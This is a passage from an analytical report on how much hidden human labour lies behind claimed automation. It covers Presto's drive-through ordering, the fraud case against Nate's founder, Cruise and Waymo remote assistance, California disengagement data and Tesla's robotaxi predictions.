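Amazon and The Information never agreed on what the figure of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales counted. US authorities have investigated two smaller companies over similar questions, and the resulting documents describe the human work in more detail. Presto Automation sold voice ordering for drive-through restaurants, and remote agents entered most or all of the orders taken with its own software. Nate's founder said the company's shopping app used AI to complete purchases, but prosecutors allege that it automated almost none of them.

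### How Presto Voice took an order

Presto had earned most of its revenue from tablets that let diners pay at the table. In 2021 it began to offer Presto Voice, which takes orders at the drive-through. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025), which settled an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out how the product developed. Until September 2022 every unit ran on software from another company, Hi Auto. Presto then began to install units with its own software, which handled an order as follows:

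1. The customer spoke, and speech recognition turned the words into text.
2. The text appeared on the screen of a human agent, often in the Philippines or India.
3. The agent entered the order into the ordering system.
4. The software turned the confirmation into audio and played it to the customer.

The software could not process an order without the third step, so a person worked on every order. In June 2023 Presto began testing a version that could enter some orders by itself. Agents still entered about 70% of orders at the test sites between then and December.

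People also supervised the remaining 30% of orders. Presto Automation told investors in its *Form 8-K* of December 14, 2023 that a human supervisor checked that the AI was entering the order accurately and stood ready to correct it. The intervention rate at the test sites was therefore about 70% if only orders typed by people count, and 100% if supervision counts too.

### What the 95% measured

In five registration statements filed between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that its product eliminated human order taking. It also gave investors rates for "automated order completion" and "non-intervention", and used the two interchangeably. In presentations in 2022 and January 2023, it put automated order completion at 95% to 99% at Checkers restaurants, which used Hi Auto's software. Checkers was its largest voice customer. In the January presentation, Presto also said that Presto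 Voice had consistently achieved non-intervention rates above 95%.

The rates counted an order as an intervention only if a restaurant employee had to take it over. If an agent in Manila typed the whole order and nobody at the restaurant stepped in, Presto counted no intervention. The table shows how much this definition affected the rates in December 2023 at restaurants using Presto's own software.

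| What counts as an intervention | Share of orders |
|---|---|
| A restaurant employee takes over | 15% on average |
| A remote agent enters the order, at test sites | about 70% |
| A remote agent enters the order, at all other sites | 100% |
| A remote agent enters or supervises the order | 100% |

The non-intervention rate is useful to a restaurant owner because it shows how often the system interrupts the kitchen, but it is a poor guide to autonomy. If Presto hired more skilled agents, they would solve more problems before restaurant staff had to, and the rate would rise while the system used as much human labour or more.

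Accuracy figures have the same weakness. A November 2021 press release advertised speech recognition with over 94% accuracy. Two months later, a Presto executive told a colleague that accuracy was not a major concern with humans in the loop and could reach "95% or more with humans".

In October 2022 another executive warned against using the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody supervised the system. In January 2023 a different executive objected that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95% to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". That was a slight exaggeration, since the software transcribed customers' speech, but people were processing all the orders.

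The 95% to 99% rates for Hi Auto's software are harder to interpret because the share of the work that people did remotely is unknown. Presto's executives knew that people supported the system to some extent, but the SEC found that the company did not understand in detail how much. Hi Auto had supplied the data, and Presto had not independently verified it.

*Drive-thru fast food restaurants are rolling out chatbots to take orders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeated Presto's claim of 95% order completion alongside $3,000 in monthly savings per restaurant, but left out the company's definition of the completion rate. Even an analyst who covered Presto's shares had assumed that the rates counted any human intervention.

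Presto corrected its public statements in stages after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site agents entered, reviewed and corrected orders. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed an agent. Four weeks later it said that this figure applied only to the few test sites, and that 100% of orders at all other sites needed one.

### Later figures and the fate of the product

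Agents entered 100% of orders when Presto's own software launched in September 2022 and about 70% when the tests began nine months later. If the share had kept falling at that pace, it would have halved every 17 or 18 months. This estimate is rough and depends on which restaurants it covers.

But Presto chose the test sites, and most restaurants were still using the old version. If a tenth of the restaurants had the new version in December 2023, and each restaurant took the same number of orders, agents would have entered 97% of orders overall, down from 100% fifteen months earlier. At that rate the share would take 28 years to halve. Neither estimate is a sound forecast, because both treat a single software release as a steady trend. The SEC gives the same figure of about 70% for the whole period from June to December, which suggests little improvement after the tests began.

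In its December 2023 notice, Presto aimed to have the new version running at more than 80% of the restaurants on its own software by March 31, 2024. It also projected that its contracted locations would grow from 404 to 1,270 by the end of that year. The SEC's order gives no later figure for orders completed without an agent.

Presto Automation had a financial reason to use fewer agents. In a list of risks for investors, it warned that its business might suffer if it could not "optimize the number of human agents" that Presto Voice required. It later introduced a feature, Pure AI, that sends orders directly to restaurant staff when the software cannot finish them. The company expected this to shorten delays and reduce the need for staff to step in.

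Without remote agents, only restaurant employees can rescue a failed order, so how often they intervene is a much better measure of how often the software needs help. A non-intervention rate of 85% under Pure AI would therefore be a far greater technical achievement than the 85% that Presto reported in 2023.

Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024. That December, a group led by the investment firm Remus Capital bought the company's assets at auction (Presto Automation, 2025) and renamed it Presto Phoenix. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that the new owners invested $18 million and kept the staff, the customers and Presto Voice. As a private company, Presto Phoenix no longer has to file the kind of reports in which Presto disclosed its use of agents.

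### The charges against Nate's founder

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 and opened its app to the public in July 2020. A shopper who found a pair of shoes on any retailer's website could tap "buy", and Nate would choose the size, fill in the payment and delivery details, and confirm the purchase. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each carrying a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC sued him at the same time.

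The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* puts the app's true automation rate at "effectively zero percent" while Nate was claiming to use AI. Nate had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but prosecutors say the technology never completed purchases consistently. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center placed the orders by hand. When a deadly storm hit the Philippines in October 2021, Nate set up another call center, according to CBS News. Combs (2025), in *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged*, reports that contractors in Romania also completed purchases.

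According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger in February 2020 for the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the sites that Nate's target customers used most. He excluded problems such as declined cards and assumed a user base that represented the entire world. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at the time.

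A test purchase would not have revealed the human labour. Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to complete investors' orders by hand. He also gave staff a list of potential investors' email addresses so that they could prioritise those investors' later orders. Speed might have been a better clue, because Saniger told one fund that orders took 10 seconds on average, and the SEC says manual processing took substantially longer. But an investor on the priority list would have seen unusually fast service.

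Nate had a dashboard showing its automation rate, but prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret. In June 2021 an employee who worked on automation messaged Saniger that the rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate completed a funding round of about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares. The SEC says Nate raised over $42 million in total, while the Justice Department says more than $40 million.

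The rate rose above zero after Saniger had engineers build bots, simpler programs that follow set steps on particular websites, as the holiday season approached in autumn 2021. The SEC acknowledges that the app then began to complete "a significant portion" of transactions without manual work, but does not give the share. The bots could handle only sites that Nate had prepared them for. Saniger himself had told investors in his pitch that bots crash whenever a shop adds a product or permanently changes its design.

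The difference between AI and bots matters to the fraud case because Saniger had told investors that Nate did not use bots. It matters less for counting human fallback, since a purchase completed by a simple bot needs no more human work than one completed by advanced AI. But if bots break when websites change, the intervention rate could rise again.

In June 2022 The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. Nate could not complete its next funding round, and the company closed in January 2023. Investors lost almost all of their money.

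### Saniger's defence and the state of the case

MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported in December that Saniger had pleaded not guilty. The court set a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain. The charges have not been proven.

Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's review of the case, quotes the explanation Saniger allegedly gave after the 2022 article, which was that Nate used people only to check payment risk, label data, help train the AI and complete purchases in certain "edge cases". Most of those jobs would not count as human fallback. The explanation also came after Nate had introduced its bots, so it could be closer to the truth for mid-2022 than for June 2021. The public charges do not include enough information to tell how close, although according to them manual teams were still working alongside the bots.

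When Quinn Emanuel published its review in June 2026, both the criminal case and the SEC's lawsuit were at an early stage. The SEC had first needed to serve Saniger with its complaint in Spain. In the criminal case, pretrial motions were due in September and the court had scheduled a status conference for November 5, so a verdict in 2026 was unlikely. Quinn Emanuel describes the matter as the first of its kind to head toward trial instead of a settlement. At trial, the defence could challenge the government's account of the automation rate, which no court has yet tested.

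### How the law treats false automation claims

Both cases concern what the companies told investors about having people finish a machine's work, a practice that is legal in itself. The SEC found that Presto had violated a section of the Securities Act that requires only negligence, so it did not have to show that anyone meant to deceive. The SEC accuses Nate's founder, Saniger, of deceiving investors knowingly or recklessly, which is harder to prove.

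Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed not to commit further violations. *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (Perera, 2025) describes the settlement as non-monetary. The SEC said it had considered Presto's financial condition and cooperation.

Quinn Emanuel argues that such cases apply old rules to a new industry. One precedent is the blood-testing company Theranos, which the SEC accused of running most samples on modified commercial machines instead of its own device. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 over AI claims that the SEC found to be false. Private lawsuits have also increased, from seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023 to fifteen in 2024 and sixteen in 2025, according to a Quinn Emanuel footnote.

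Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reports that the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements, has also objected to demonstrations that imply performance the AI cannot consistently deliver.

These rules punish companies for publishing a false automation rate but do not generally require them to publish a true one. A cautious company can reduce its legal risk by publishing nothing, which leaves forecasters with less data. Enforcement can also make more data available, as it did with Presto, whose most useful figures appeared only after the SEC began to investigate.

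### Using a company's automation rate in a forecast

Presto's and Nate's claims would have misled a forecaster by similar amounts. Someone who took Presto's 95% to cover all human help would have assumed that people stepped in on 5% of orders, but at restaurants with Presto's own software, people worked on every order. The error is a factor of 20, or 4.3 halvings. Saniger's 93% to 97% implies that people were needed for 3% to 7% of purchases. If the true share was close to 100%, as the government alleges, the error is between 3.8 and 5.1 halvings. Even if the human share halved every year, either error would make a product look four or five years more advanced than it was.

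Presto's figure was more useful than Saniger's because it measured something real. Once Presto disclosed how many orders its agents entered, an outsider could replace the misleading rate with a better one and track it from there. If the charges against Saniger are true, his figure did not describe the product's performance. The only usable number for Nate is the "essentially zero" of June 2021, and one number is not enough to calculate a halving time. Bots arrived a few months later, which also shows how suddenly a rate can change when a company adopts a different method.

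Intervention rates also don't measure reductions in human work per order while people still work on every order. Presto's first version and Nate's app, as the government describes it, both had an intervention rate of about 100%, although Presto's software did part of each job. Suppose better transcription had cut an agent's work from 60 seconds per order to 30. Presto would have needed half as much human labour, but its intervention rate would still have been 100%. At that stage, minutes of human work per order would be a better measure of progress, but neither company's public figures include it.

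Claims of hidden human labour can also be false. Builder.ai, a London start-up that sold app development, is an example. After it collapsed in May 2025, a widely shared story claimed that 700 engineers in India had posed as its AI assistant, Natasha. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, interviewed former employees and reported that the story was false. The former employees said a small team had built a real code-generation tool, while the company's many other developers did ordinary programming work.

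The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Builder.ai exaggerated its use of AI, and the company collapsed after reports that it had overstated its sales. But a large human workforce does not by itself show that people were impersonating software. A forecaster who treated all 700 people as hidden fallback would have concluded that Natasha did nothing, much as some readers concluded that Amazon's reviewers were remote cashiers.

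## Cruise and Waymo: remote help for driverless taxis

Companies that run driverless taxis acknowledge that people help the cars, but they rarely publish how often. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, gave a rate in November 2023, after it had stopped its service. Waymo has published how many people it has on duty, but not how often they help its cars. The record for Waymo's test cars in California covers a longer period. Those cars needed their safety drivers less and less often until 2020. The rate of driver takeovers then jumped, and it has barely improved since 2022.

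### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches roadworks where the traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern. Together with Waymo's letter to Senator Markey of February 2026, it shows how a request works:

1. The software is unsure which lane the cones close, so it sends a question. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed. Meanwhile it stays in control and keeps looking for the answer itself.
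2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free assistant whom the company has certified for that type of request.
3. The assistant looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The assistant replies, in this case by confirming which lane is closed. In other cases the assistant can ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex ones, propose a path.
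5. The software compares the reply with what its sensors show at that moment, and then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car holds back from a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.
6. The assistant returns to a common pool and takes the next request from any car. If the first car still cannot move, a roadside crew may have to collect it.

Waymo puts the average time between question and reply at "a matter of seconds", and the software usually finds the answer first.

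Other requests take much longer. The simplest job is checking whether a car is empty or clean, while a senior team in the United States responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. A count of sessions would give that call the same weight as a check on whether a car is clean.

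Waymo has built one tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained assistant can use it to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that even without such a tool the assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. Whether they are drivers matters more for law and licensing than for counting human help, because an assistant who proposes a path around an obstacle has done part of the work even if the car steers itself.

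### Cruise's figures for 2023

In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 workers per vehicle and that they often intervened. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that people assisted the cars 2–4% of the time. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, the company then told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically began every four to five miles and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

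These numbers are compatible because one measures how often the cars get help and the other measures how much of the time they get it. At an assumed average of 12 mph, four to five miles take 20 to 25 minutes. If a person is helping for 2–4% of that time, each session lasts between 24 seconds and a minute. Frequent help can therefore take up little time, especially as Cruise's cars often opened a session before it was certain they would need one.

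The ratio of assistants to cars also fits. With each car receiving help 2–4% of the time, 15 to 20 cars keep one assistant busy for 30–80% of a shift, leaving the rest as spare capacity. Vogt said that Cruise deliberately had more assistants than it needed on average, because a small fleet can produce sudden bursts of requests.

The figure of 1.5 workers per car covers much more than remote assistance. Vogt believed it included people who clean, charge and maintain the cars. It also counts all employees, whereas the ratio of one remote assistant to 15 or 20 cars counts only those on duty. Keeping one seat filled day and night takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so Cruise would have needed 0.21 to 0.28 assistants on its payroll per car, or between a seventh and a fifth of the 1.5 workers.

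### Vogt's cost argument

Vogt wrote that the share of time spent on help was already so low that "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further". He added that human review was very useful in some situations.

Cruise's staffing figures support him. Suppose a remote assistant costs $30 an hour, including overheads. With one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, that is $1.50 to $2 per car-hour, compared with $30 for a driver at the same rate. Cruise had therefore already removed at least 93% of the cost of driving labour. Halving its remote staff would have saved at most another dollar per car-hour and cut its 1.5 workers per car by less than a tenth. Engineers could probably save more by making the cars easier to clean or charge.

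If Vogt was right, an intervention rate can stop falling long before the technology reaches its limit, because nobody has enough reason to reduce it further. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would then predict that human help will end sooner than it actually does.

The argument is weaker for a very large fleet. At Cruise's ratio, 100,000 cars would need 5,000 to 6,700 assistants on duty at all times, and more than 20,000 on the payroll. Wages are also not the only drawback of remote help, because a car waiting for an answer delays its passenger and may block a road.

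Cruise never reached that size. In October 2023 one of its cars injured a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California ordered the company to halt after finding that it had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles (Teague, *Shocker*). Vogt resigned that November. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, but not remote assistance.

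### What seven companies told Senator Markey

The seven companies that withheld their intervention rates were Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Aurora replied only that the frequency "varies". Nuro said that disclosing details could create security weaknesses. Tesla did not address the question in its published reply.

Waymo said in its letter that it tracks requests for remote help by city and time of day, and compares them with forecasts of trips and miles, to plan staffing. It refused to share the figures because competitors could learn from them how its engineering was progressing, and argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to how well the software performs.

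That objection does not apply to Markey's other question, about the share of sessions that changed the car's plan. Competitive harm is a more plausible reason for refusing to answer it. Since all seven companies refused, it is impossible to tell from the refusals which of them has a poor rate.

Waymo claimed that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" requests per mile and that it expected this to continue. Motional described one way such a decline can happen. It saves the paths people have reviewed and uses them as training data, so that its cars need less help in similar situations later.

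Markey's office found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with assistants overseas. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's licence instead of an American one. If Waymo pays them less than American staff, Vogt's argument applies more strongly to Waymo, because each request for help it eliminates saves less money.

### The ceiling on help per trip

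Waymo's letter says that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, including the senior emergency team, as Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) confirms. In February 2026 they supported a fleet of over 3,000 cars, which provided more than 400,000 paid trips and drove more than four million miles a week. A week has 168 hours, so:

70 assistants × 168 hours × 60 minutes = 705,600 minutes a week

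705,600 minutes ÷ 400,000 trips = about 1.8 minutes per paid trip

Waymo's assistants therefore cannot spend more than about 1.8 minutes on the average paid trip, or 11 seconds per mile. They spend less in practice because they sometimes wait for requests. At the assumed $30 an hour, the cost is at most 88 cents a trip.

The ceiling covers only remote assistance, which was probably the smaller part of the human work at Cruise too. It leaves out the staff who talk to passengers, the crews who collect stranded cars, the people who clean and charge the fleet, and outside workers such as the door closers in Atlanta.

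Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treats the number of remote assistants as important evidence of whether the service can grow. That is right as far as costs are concerned, but the number is much weaker evidence that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did.

If Cruise's ratio of 15 to 20 cars per assistant counted only cars in service, Waymo's staffing in 2026 was similar to Cruise's in 2023, or moderately leaner. Waymo had 43 cars per assistant across its fleet of 3,000, but many of those cars are parked or charging at any given moment. Four million miles a week at an average of 15 mph would put only about 1,590 cars on the road at once, or 23 per assistant. The ratio would be 28 at 12 mph and 17 at 20 mph.

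The ceiling also does not determine the rate of requests. If assistants were busy half the time and each request took them 30 seconds, they would handle one request every 5.7 miles, which is close to Cruise's rate. If they were busy a tenth of the time, they would handle one every 28 miles. Waymo's published figures are compatible with both rates, which differ by more than two halvings.

By November 2026 the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars. Waymo has not said whether the number of assistants also grew, so it is unclear whether each assistant now covers more cars.

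### Disengagements in California

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated cars to report disengagements annually. A disengagement is a switch from automated driving back to a human driver during a road test. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes reportable disengagements as those in which a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or another concern.

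The table's figures through 2023 come from Waymo's annual filings with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The 2025 figures come from *New CA DMV Numbers*, a press release by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. Waymo's first filing covers about 14 months, when the company was still Google's self-driving project.

| Report | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
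| 2015 | 0.42 million | 341 | 1,200 |
| 2016 | 0.64 million | 124 | 5,100 |
| 2017 | 0.35 million | 63 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 1.27 million | 114 | 11,200 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,200 |
| 2020 | 0.63 million | 21 | 29,900 |
| 2021 | 2.33 million | 292 | 8,000 |
| 2022 | 2.90 million | 170 | 17,100 |
| 2023 | 3.67 million | 212 | 17,300 |
| 2025 | 3.35 million | 174 | 19,200 |

The table omits 2024, when Waymo drove fewer miles per disengagement than in 2025.

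From 2015 to 2025 the disengagement rate fell by a factor of about 15.5, which means it halved about every 2.5 years. A trend line fitted to every year in the table gives a halving time of 3.2 years.

Between 2015 and 2020, the disengagement rate halved about every 13 months. It then almost quadrupled in a single year, and in 2025 it was still more than 50% higher than in 2020. Extending the 2015–2020 trend would have predicted one disengagement every 720,000 miles by 2025, 37 times the actual figure of 19,200 miles.

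The reversal in 2021 is probably due in part to an unusually good 2020. The pandemic had interrupted testing, and 21 events are few enough for chance to matter. In 2021, Waymo drove almost four times as many miles, expanded its testing in San Francisco's dense traffic and began carrying members of the public there with safety drivers. Harder streets can raise the rate even if the software is improving.

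Later figures are also incomplete, because companies do not have to report disengagements for cars that run under a deployment permit, which a commercial driverless service needs. As Waymo moved the driving it had mastered into that service, its test reports increasingly covered driving it had not yet mastered. The reported rate can therefore stay level while the taxis customers use improve. The reports also leave out simulation, private roads and other states, and the DMV warns that they are not designed for comparing companies.

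Results from other companies are at least as unsteady. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Zoox drove about 60,700 miles per disengagement, three times as far as Waymo, but had only 20 disengagements. If the expected count were 20, chance could easily produce anything from 11 to 29. Over the same distance, 11 disengagements would give about 110,000 miles per disengagement, and 29 would give about 42,000.

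The most serious limitation is that disengagements and requests for remote help are different events. A safety driver takes over to deal with a failure or a danger, often within a second, while a remote assistant gives guidance to a car that may be standing still. Cruise reported nine disengagements in about 860,000 test miles in 2022, or one every 96,000 miles. A year later it said its driverless cars opened a remote session every four to five miles, about 20,000 times as often. Cruise could therefore truthfully report a very low disengagement rate while its cars regularly depended on remote advice.

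In February 2026 the DMV said that it expected to finalize new rules that year. They would drop disengagement reports and require companies to count other events:

- Traffic violations for which police issue a notice to the company.
- Failures of systems that the car needs for driving, both in tests with a safety driver and in deployment.
- Driverless cars that become immobilized, in testing or in deployment.
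- Hard braking during tests, defined as slowing by more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second on roads with limits of 35 mph or more.

Companies would also report miles driven and crashes. The count of immobilized cars is the closest measure of human fallback, and unlike disengagement counts, it would cover the taxis that customers use. But it would leave out the short questions that make up most remote assistance, and it would start a new series that can't be connected to the old disengagement counts.

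### The San Francisco power cut

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, already collects a similar figure. It defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo treats its quarterly figures as confidential, but it released them for one day after the power cut of December 20, 2025.

Waymo (2026), in a filing with the commission, describes how the problem built up. The power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual volume, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended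 the service at 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stoppage events, an average of almost two per car. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo had to retrieve the car by hand in the rest, at most 63 cases. Some of those cars were already parked out of the way. Emergency workers moved two cars.

The total overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes cars stuck in ordinary jams. Waymo adds that nobody can tell, without reviewing each stop, whether the car needed the help it got. Without a figure for a normal day, outsiders also cannot calculate how much the rate rose.

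An example with invented numbers shows why the fallback failed so suddenly. Suppose that each of the 829 cars reached a dark junction every two minutes and requested confirmation, and that each reply took 30 seconds. The cars would send about 415 requests a minute. Seventy assistants could answer only 140 a minute, even if they ignored every other city. The queue would grow by about 275 requests a minute until the cars stopped sending them or left the road. To keep up, Waymo would have needed about 207 assistants, nearly three times as many as it has on duty.

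Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic signals rise sharply, and they can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In the invented example, cutting requests by two thirds would have worked as well as tripling the staff. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can call in more of them or reduce the number of taxis available.

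Companies also design their vehicles to remain safe when no remote assistant responds. Aurora's driverless trucks, for example, would pull off the freeway. But a car that waits at a junction may keep its passenger safe and still block everyone else. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) raises a related problem after a shooting in Austin, Texas. Remote assistants respond to requests from the car, but in an emergency the police or bystanders may need the car to act immediately.

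### The school bus in Austin

Remote assistance can also cause errors. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading children, and Waymo's cars in Austin had repeatedly failed to do so. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company traced the incidents to software that might make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo updated the software on November 17, 2025, and issued a recall in December covering 3,067 vehicles.

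NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle in either direction to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car's software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it illegally. There was no crash, and the findings are preliminary.

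All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites this case as a reason for doubt. Software can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. It has less basis for rejecting an answer when it has requested help because its own assessment was uncertain. Markey's office also wonders whether the assistant lacked an American driver's licence, which seems unlikely because the assistant worked in Novi, Michigan.

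This session would look like a success in a count of interventions, because the assistant answered quickly and the car continued without a long stop. Only a separate count of violations or crashes per session would show the error.

The problem with school buses continued after the recall. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, opened an inquiry into whether the software update had failed (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Most of the violations had occurred after Waymo installed the update. The public accounts do not show how many of these involved a remote assistant.

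### Freeways in November 2026

Waymo's remote assistants can help only after a car sends a request, and they do not watch the cars. If the software misjudges a situation without detecting the error, the assistants may never learn of it. Closed freeway lanes appear to be one such situation.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 taxis that might enter closed freeway construction zones at speed (Dent, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, 2026). On November 5 three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing all lanes of traffic. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that even human drivers who have never seen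 this manoeuvre usually stay behind the officers, because they can guess what the officers want.

The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways from November 11, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the incident on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company then paused freeway driving everywhere. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was its second halt of the year on California's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

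On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who then became hidden from view. Waymo had finished a software update for this second problem on November 6.

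Leaving the freeways also affects any count of interventions. Waymo's cars no longer encounter the freeway situations that confused them, so requests for help per hour may fall even if the software hasn't improved. Requests per mile may rise because city traffic is slower.

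## Tesla's robotaxis and their promised dates

Tesla, like Waymo, does not publish its intervention rate, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, has given dates for unsupervised driving almost every year since 2016. The public first rode in a Tesla taxi with no employee inside on January 22, 2026, years after most of those dates. The service then grew quickly, while Tesla's staff continued to move stuck cars remotely.

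### Musk's predictions since 2016

The table lists Musk's main predictions and the delay from each predicted date to January 22, 2026, counting "this year" as December 31. Autopilot and its successor, Full Self-Driving (FSD), are driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road.

| Said | Musk's words | Due | What existed on that date | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
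| June 2016 | "less than two years away from complete autonomy" | June 2018 | Autopilot | 7.6 years |
| October 2016 | Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | December 2017 | Autopilot; no such demonstration | 8.1 years |
| May 2017 | Drivers can sleep at the wheel in "about two years" | May 2019 | Autopilot | 6.7 years |
| November 2018 | "I think we'll get to full self-driving next year" | December 2019 | Autopilot | 6.1 years |
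| April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis" | December 2020 | No taxis; a test version of FSD for a few owners | 5.1 years |
| January 2021 | "highly confident the car will drive itself" more reliably than a human | December 2021 | Test version of FSD, supervised | 4.1 years |
| April 2022 | On matching human ability: "I think we will achieve that this year" | December 2022 | FSD open to all North American buyers, supervised | 3.1 years |
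| July 2023 | "better than human by the end of this year" | December 2023 | FSD, supervised | 2.1 years |
| October 2024 | "unsupervised FSD in Texas and California next year" | December 2025 | Taxis with an employee in every car | 3 weeks in Texas; over 11 months so far in California |
| January 2025 | "unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June" | June 2025 | Paid taxis with an employee in every car | 7 months |
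| September 2025 | "Should be no safety driver by end of year" | December 2025 | Employees still in the cars | 3 weeks for the first cars; about 7 months for all of Austin |

This method favors Musk because several of his predictions went beyond taxi rides in Austin. Owners still cannot sleep at the wheel, and Tesla has far fewer than a million robotaxis.

The slips get smaller down the table mainly because each is measured to the same day, and Musk's promised dates kept getting closer to it. The promised wait is a better guide. In June 2016 Musk expected complete autonomy within two years, and in January 2025 he expected an unsupervised taxi service within five months. The promised date moved 84 months later during the 103 months between those statements, so the wait he estimated shrank by only about two months per year.

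Musk's later predictions were more accurate. Until 2023, the actual wait was four to eight times as long as the promised one. For the three predictions from October 2024 onward, it was between one and two and a half times as long, if the first few cars in Texas count. By then Musk was mostly predicting the start of a local service, which is easier to schedule than a general ability to drive.

Extending the earlier trend would have produced too pessimistic a forecast. If the remaining time had kept shrinking by two months a year, the five months left in January 2025 would have run out in spring 2027, more than a year after the rides began. Musk occasionally hedged, adding to his July 2023 prediction, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

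Three more of Musk's predictions have deadlines at the end of December 2026. He said in April 2025 that "millions of Teslas" would drive fully autonomously in the second half of 2026, in July 2025 that owners could add their cars to the taxi fleet during 2026, and in January 2026 that the taxi service would probably reach "dozens of major cities" by the end of the year. In early December, the service ran without an employee in the car in eight metropolitan areas, all in Texas and Florida.

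### From the passenger seat to a remote desk

Tesla opened the Austin service to invited passengers on June 22, 2025. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) put the fleet at about a dozen Model Y cars, each with an employee in the front seat. The driver's seat was empty, and this safety monitor sat on the passenger side and could press a button to make an emergency stop.

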